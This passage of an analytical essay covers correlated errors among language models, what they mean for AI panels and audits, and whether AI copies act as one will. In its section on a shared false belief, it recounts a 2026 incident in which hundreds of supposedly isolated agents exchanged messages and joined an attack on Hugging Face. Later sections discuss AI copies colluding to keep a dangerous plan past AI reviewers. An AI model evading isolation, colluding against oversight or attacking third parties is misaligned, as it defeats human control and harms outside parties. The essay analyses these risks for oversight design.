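The table measures how much information a group adds. It doesn't show how often a majority vote will be right, which also depends on how accurate the judges are. It doesn't apply to work the group divides up, where extra copies can save time even if they share every error.

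### Measurements of shared errors

Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, measured r for copies of one model. They had 15 models estimate quantities that nobody can know exactly, and collected about 2.5 million answers to 529 questions. They measured errors in powers of ten, so an answer ten times too high could cancel one ten times too low. Errors rarely cancelled, because two answers from the same model typically had an r of 0.91. Thirty copies were therefore worth about 1.1 independent judges, and a team of thirty had an error only 1.7% smaller than a single agent's.

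Making the models' choice of words more random changed the team's error by about 1% at most. After three rounds of debate, the spread of answers within a team had fallen by 93%, but the error the copies shared was almost unchanged. An observer who saw only the final answers might take this agreement for strong evidence that they were right.

These models were fairly small, with 3 to 72 billion parameters, and Fortuna and Bertalanič had switched off the models' longer reasoning modes. Other researchers have tested stronger models from different companies. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked models which of two answers to a prompt was better. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven developers whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither.

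| Judges | Average correlation r | Independent judges they are worth |
|---|---|---|
| 30 copies of one small model | 0.91 | 1.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Nine models from seven developers | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Five small models with two prompts each | 0.21 | 3.5 |

When all nine of Kohli's models agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time. Nine independent judges of the same quality would have been unanimous and wrong on only about 0.02% of such questions. Kohli estimates that a panel of ten people would be worth four to six independent judges. This comparison is rough, because the "right" answer was whichever most human annotators chose, but it suggests that people also share many errors.

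Stronger models tend to make more similar mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found this pattern among more than 350 models. On one set of questions with three wrong options each, two models that were both wrong chose the same option 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guesses. *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (Nakayashiki and Watanabe, 2026) compared which sentences models and human readers picked out of a text. On its scale, agreement was 0.056 between two models from 2024, 0.178 between two from 2026, and about 0.04 between two readers. This is only indirect evidence about mistakes, because the study measured which sentences were chosen, not whether the choices were wrong.

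### Why some of the figures are too high

Mistakes in a test can make accurate judges look more alike than they are. Suppose two judges are each wrong on 5% of questions, independently, and the answer key is wrong on 3%. When the key is wrong, both judges usually give the right answer and are marked wrong. They then appear to be right about 92% of the time, and their measured errors have a correlation of 0.33. The three leading models in Hossain and colleagues' test were right 91–93% of the time, so a few faulty questions could account for a good part of their correlation of 0.56.

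Forecasting has a similar problem. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) reports a correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions about future events. But if two forecasters both give a fair coin a 50% chance of landing heads, their errors are identical on every toss, even though neither has made a mistake. Some of the 0.77 must therefore come from outcomes that nobody could have foreseen.

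Claims that models all write the same things also need care. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) re-examined a prominent study that counted two responses as nearly identical if they scored above 0.8 on a measure of similarity. Between 20% and 32% of pairs that expressed different ideas also scored above 0.8, because both responses answered the same prompt. Some sameness remained after Schaeffer and colleagues allowed for this.

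The result for copies of one model is more reliable than the result for different models. A bad answer key would raise both correlations, but it can't easily explain why r was 0.91 for copies and 0.59 for different models on the same questions.

### Variety against ability

Developers can reduce shared errors by mixing models, but the mixture may include worse judges. When Hossain and colleagues added five small models to a panel of six leading ones, the panel went from being equivalent to 1.9 independent judges to 3.8, and the accuracy of its majority vote rose from 90% to 91.5%. But a panel of just GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 reached 93.3%, although it was equivalent to only 1.4 independent judges. On a second set of questions, where the leading models had a much smaller advantage, the mixed panel did best.

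Fortuna and Bertalanič found that teams of five different models with similar accuracy had an error 6.6% smaller than teams of copies, but no mixed team beat the single most accurate model. In one of Kohli's tests, a majority vote of the nine models was right 78% of the time, while the best single model was right 84% of the time. These results support Thompson's doubts about a general rule that diversity beats ability. Variety is most useful when the judges are about equally good, or when nobody knows which is best.

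### A belief that hundreds of agents shared

Large numbers of agents can also agree on a false belief while they work. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) covers an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing agents it had meant to isolate from one another. About 1,200 of them exchanged messages, and about 700 later joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

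The agents concluded from a published paper about their test that the program scoring it would check how they had obtained an answer, as well as whether it was right. As far as METR knows, OpenAI had not included that check. Much of the agents' joint effort relied on this belief, and although hundreds of them worked on the problem, they did not correct the mistake.

The incident doesn't show that copies share beliefs because they are copies. The agents ran on more than one model, and they could all read the same paper and each other's messages. People who had all read one misleading document might have made the same mistake.

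### Whether copies have one will

Members of a group can make the same errors and still disagree about the group's goals. Drexler claimed that a system of AI services isn't a single agent because the system as a whole need not have a goal, just as a city's shops and workshops supply its people without a common plan.

Capable AI services could collude by secretly working together against their users, but Drexler thought such collusion would be fragile. Designers can give the systems different training and different information, limit the messages between them, and reward any system that exposes a fault in another. Suppose a dangerous plan has to get past 50 AI reviewers, each with a 10% chance of reporting it. The chance that all of them keep quiet is about 0.5% (0.9⁵⁰) if they decide independently, but 90% if they are copies that always decide alike.

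The argument that collusion is fragile therefore relies on differences between the systems, and copies lack many of them. Copies that share an objective also have nothing to bargain over, and no reason to expose one another if exposure would harm that objective. They may not need to communicate, since each can work out what the others will do from what it would do itself, like distant colonies that follow a policy agreed in advance. METR's investigation found that OpenAI's agents had found a way to exchange messages despite being isolated, which casts doubt on relying on isolation in practice.

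Copies of one model can have different objectives, like self-driving cars with identical software and different passengers. Even identical instructions can produce rivals. Two copies that are each told to maximise their own sales will compete for the same customers, whereas two copies told to maximise the company's total sales have the same goal. Copies share an objective only if their training or instructions give them a goal that stays the same whichever copy is pursuing it.

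Separate objectives don't restore independent judgement either. Kim and Garg's team simulated a job market in which each firm interviews the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms ranked applicants independently, about 0.3% of applicants (0.75²⁰) would get no interview. When each firm instead ranked them with a language model picked at random, about 20% got none, because the firms overlooked many of the same people even though they were separate and competed for staff.

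### Many voices inside one model

Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, expect the next leap in intelligence to come from billions of people working with an even larger number of AI agents, and they reject the picture of superintelligence as one enormous mind. The agents can split into copies, share out a problem and then combine their results. They argue that earlier leaps also came from new forms of social organisation. Language let each generation build on what the last one knew, and writing let institutions do things that none of their members understood. A Sumerian scribe, for example, could keep the grain accounts without knowing what role the accounts played in the economy.

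Evans and colleagues also see several perspectives at work inside a single model. When developers reward a model only for correct answers, its written reasoning comes to resemble a conversation in which different voices question and correct each other. They call this a "society of thought". They report that models became more accurate when researchers strengthened this conversational style, which suggests that it helps produce correct answers.

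This is good evidence that reasoning benefits from disagreement, but weaker evidence against a single intelligence. All the voices come from one trained model and lead to one answer, so a single large mind could contain the debate that Evans and colleagues value. Debate also can't supply a fact that every voice lacks, and in Fortuna and Bertalanič's experiment, debate between copies didn't correct the errors they shared.

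Research on the inside of models points to another kind of unity. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew, Lindsey and colleagues, 2026) compares a language model with the human brain as global workspace theory describes it. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) explains the comparison with the example of reading. While people read, their brains also control breathing and posture, but people can describe and reason about only a small part of this activity. According to the theory, that part is in a "global workspace", where many brain processes can use it.

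The researchers looked for something similar by measuring how much each pattern of activity inside the model affects what it later writes. According to MindBlog's summary, *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* (2026), a small set of patterns is available for reporting and deliberate reasoning, while most of the processing is automatic. Dehaene and Naccache, two neuroscientists who helped to develop the theory, note in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026) that these patterns are in a band of the model's middle layers.

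If the finding holds up, one running copy of a model has a shared pool of information as well as many parallel processes, which is a reason to treat that copy as one unit. This reasoning doesn't extend to a swarm of copies, because each has its own pool and can share the contents only by sending messages.

### One ruler with many controllers

The arguments against a central controller are all compatible with a single ruler. Bostrom's singleton needs one decision-making agency at the highest level, but that agency may make very few decisions. Suppose an AI governs a country through a million copies of itself, one in each neighbourhood. The copies use local information to settle a billion cases a year, from building permits to traffic. The top level decides only who may own weapons, who may train new AI systems and how to change the copies' instructions. It might make ten such decisions a year,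 and delaying one by a day would do no harm.

Delay, limited bandwidth and dispersed knowledge are all reasons to prefer this design to one in which the centre decides every case. But the country still has one ruler, who would only have a reason to delegate more if central control were inefficient. The same is true of the owner of the giant AI firm in Imas and colleagues' model.

Human rulers also delegate, but their subordinates can refuse. Suppose a ruler orders 1,000 officers to arrest the opposition and needs at least 900 of them to obey. If each officer has a 30% chance of refusing and they decide independently, about 300 will refuse and the plan is almost certain to fail. If the officers are copies of one model that decide alike, there is a 70% chance that all of them will obey. Shared judgement can also protect people, because if developers had trained the model to refuse such orders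 reliably, the ruler couldn't find a willing minority among the copies.

A single ruler also makes a country's fortunes less steady. Sah and Stiglitz (1986), in *Managerial quality in centralized versus decentralized economic systems*, concluded that the quality of managers varies more over time in a more centralised system, where a very capable person at the top strongly affects who else gets appointed. If AI managers were all copies of one model, one update could change them all at once. If ten regions each chose a model independently, good and bad choices would partly cancel out, and the average quality would vary only about a third as much as if one model were chosen for all ten.

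Evans and colleagues want AI systems to check one another for this reason. For example, a labour department's AI could audit a company's hiring software, and a court's AI could examine risk assessments produced by a government department. The auditor and the company would have separate objectives because they would answer to different people. But if both used the same model, the auditor might miss the mistakes it was meant to find. Buying the auditor's model from a different developer would probably help less than it seems, since the three leading models together were equivalent to only 1.4 judges.
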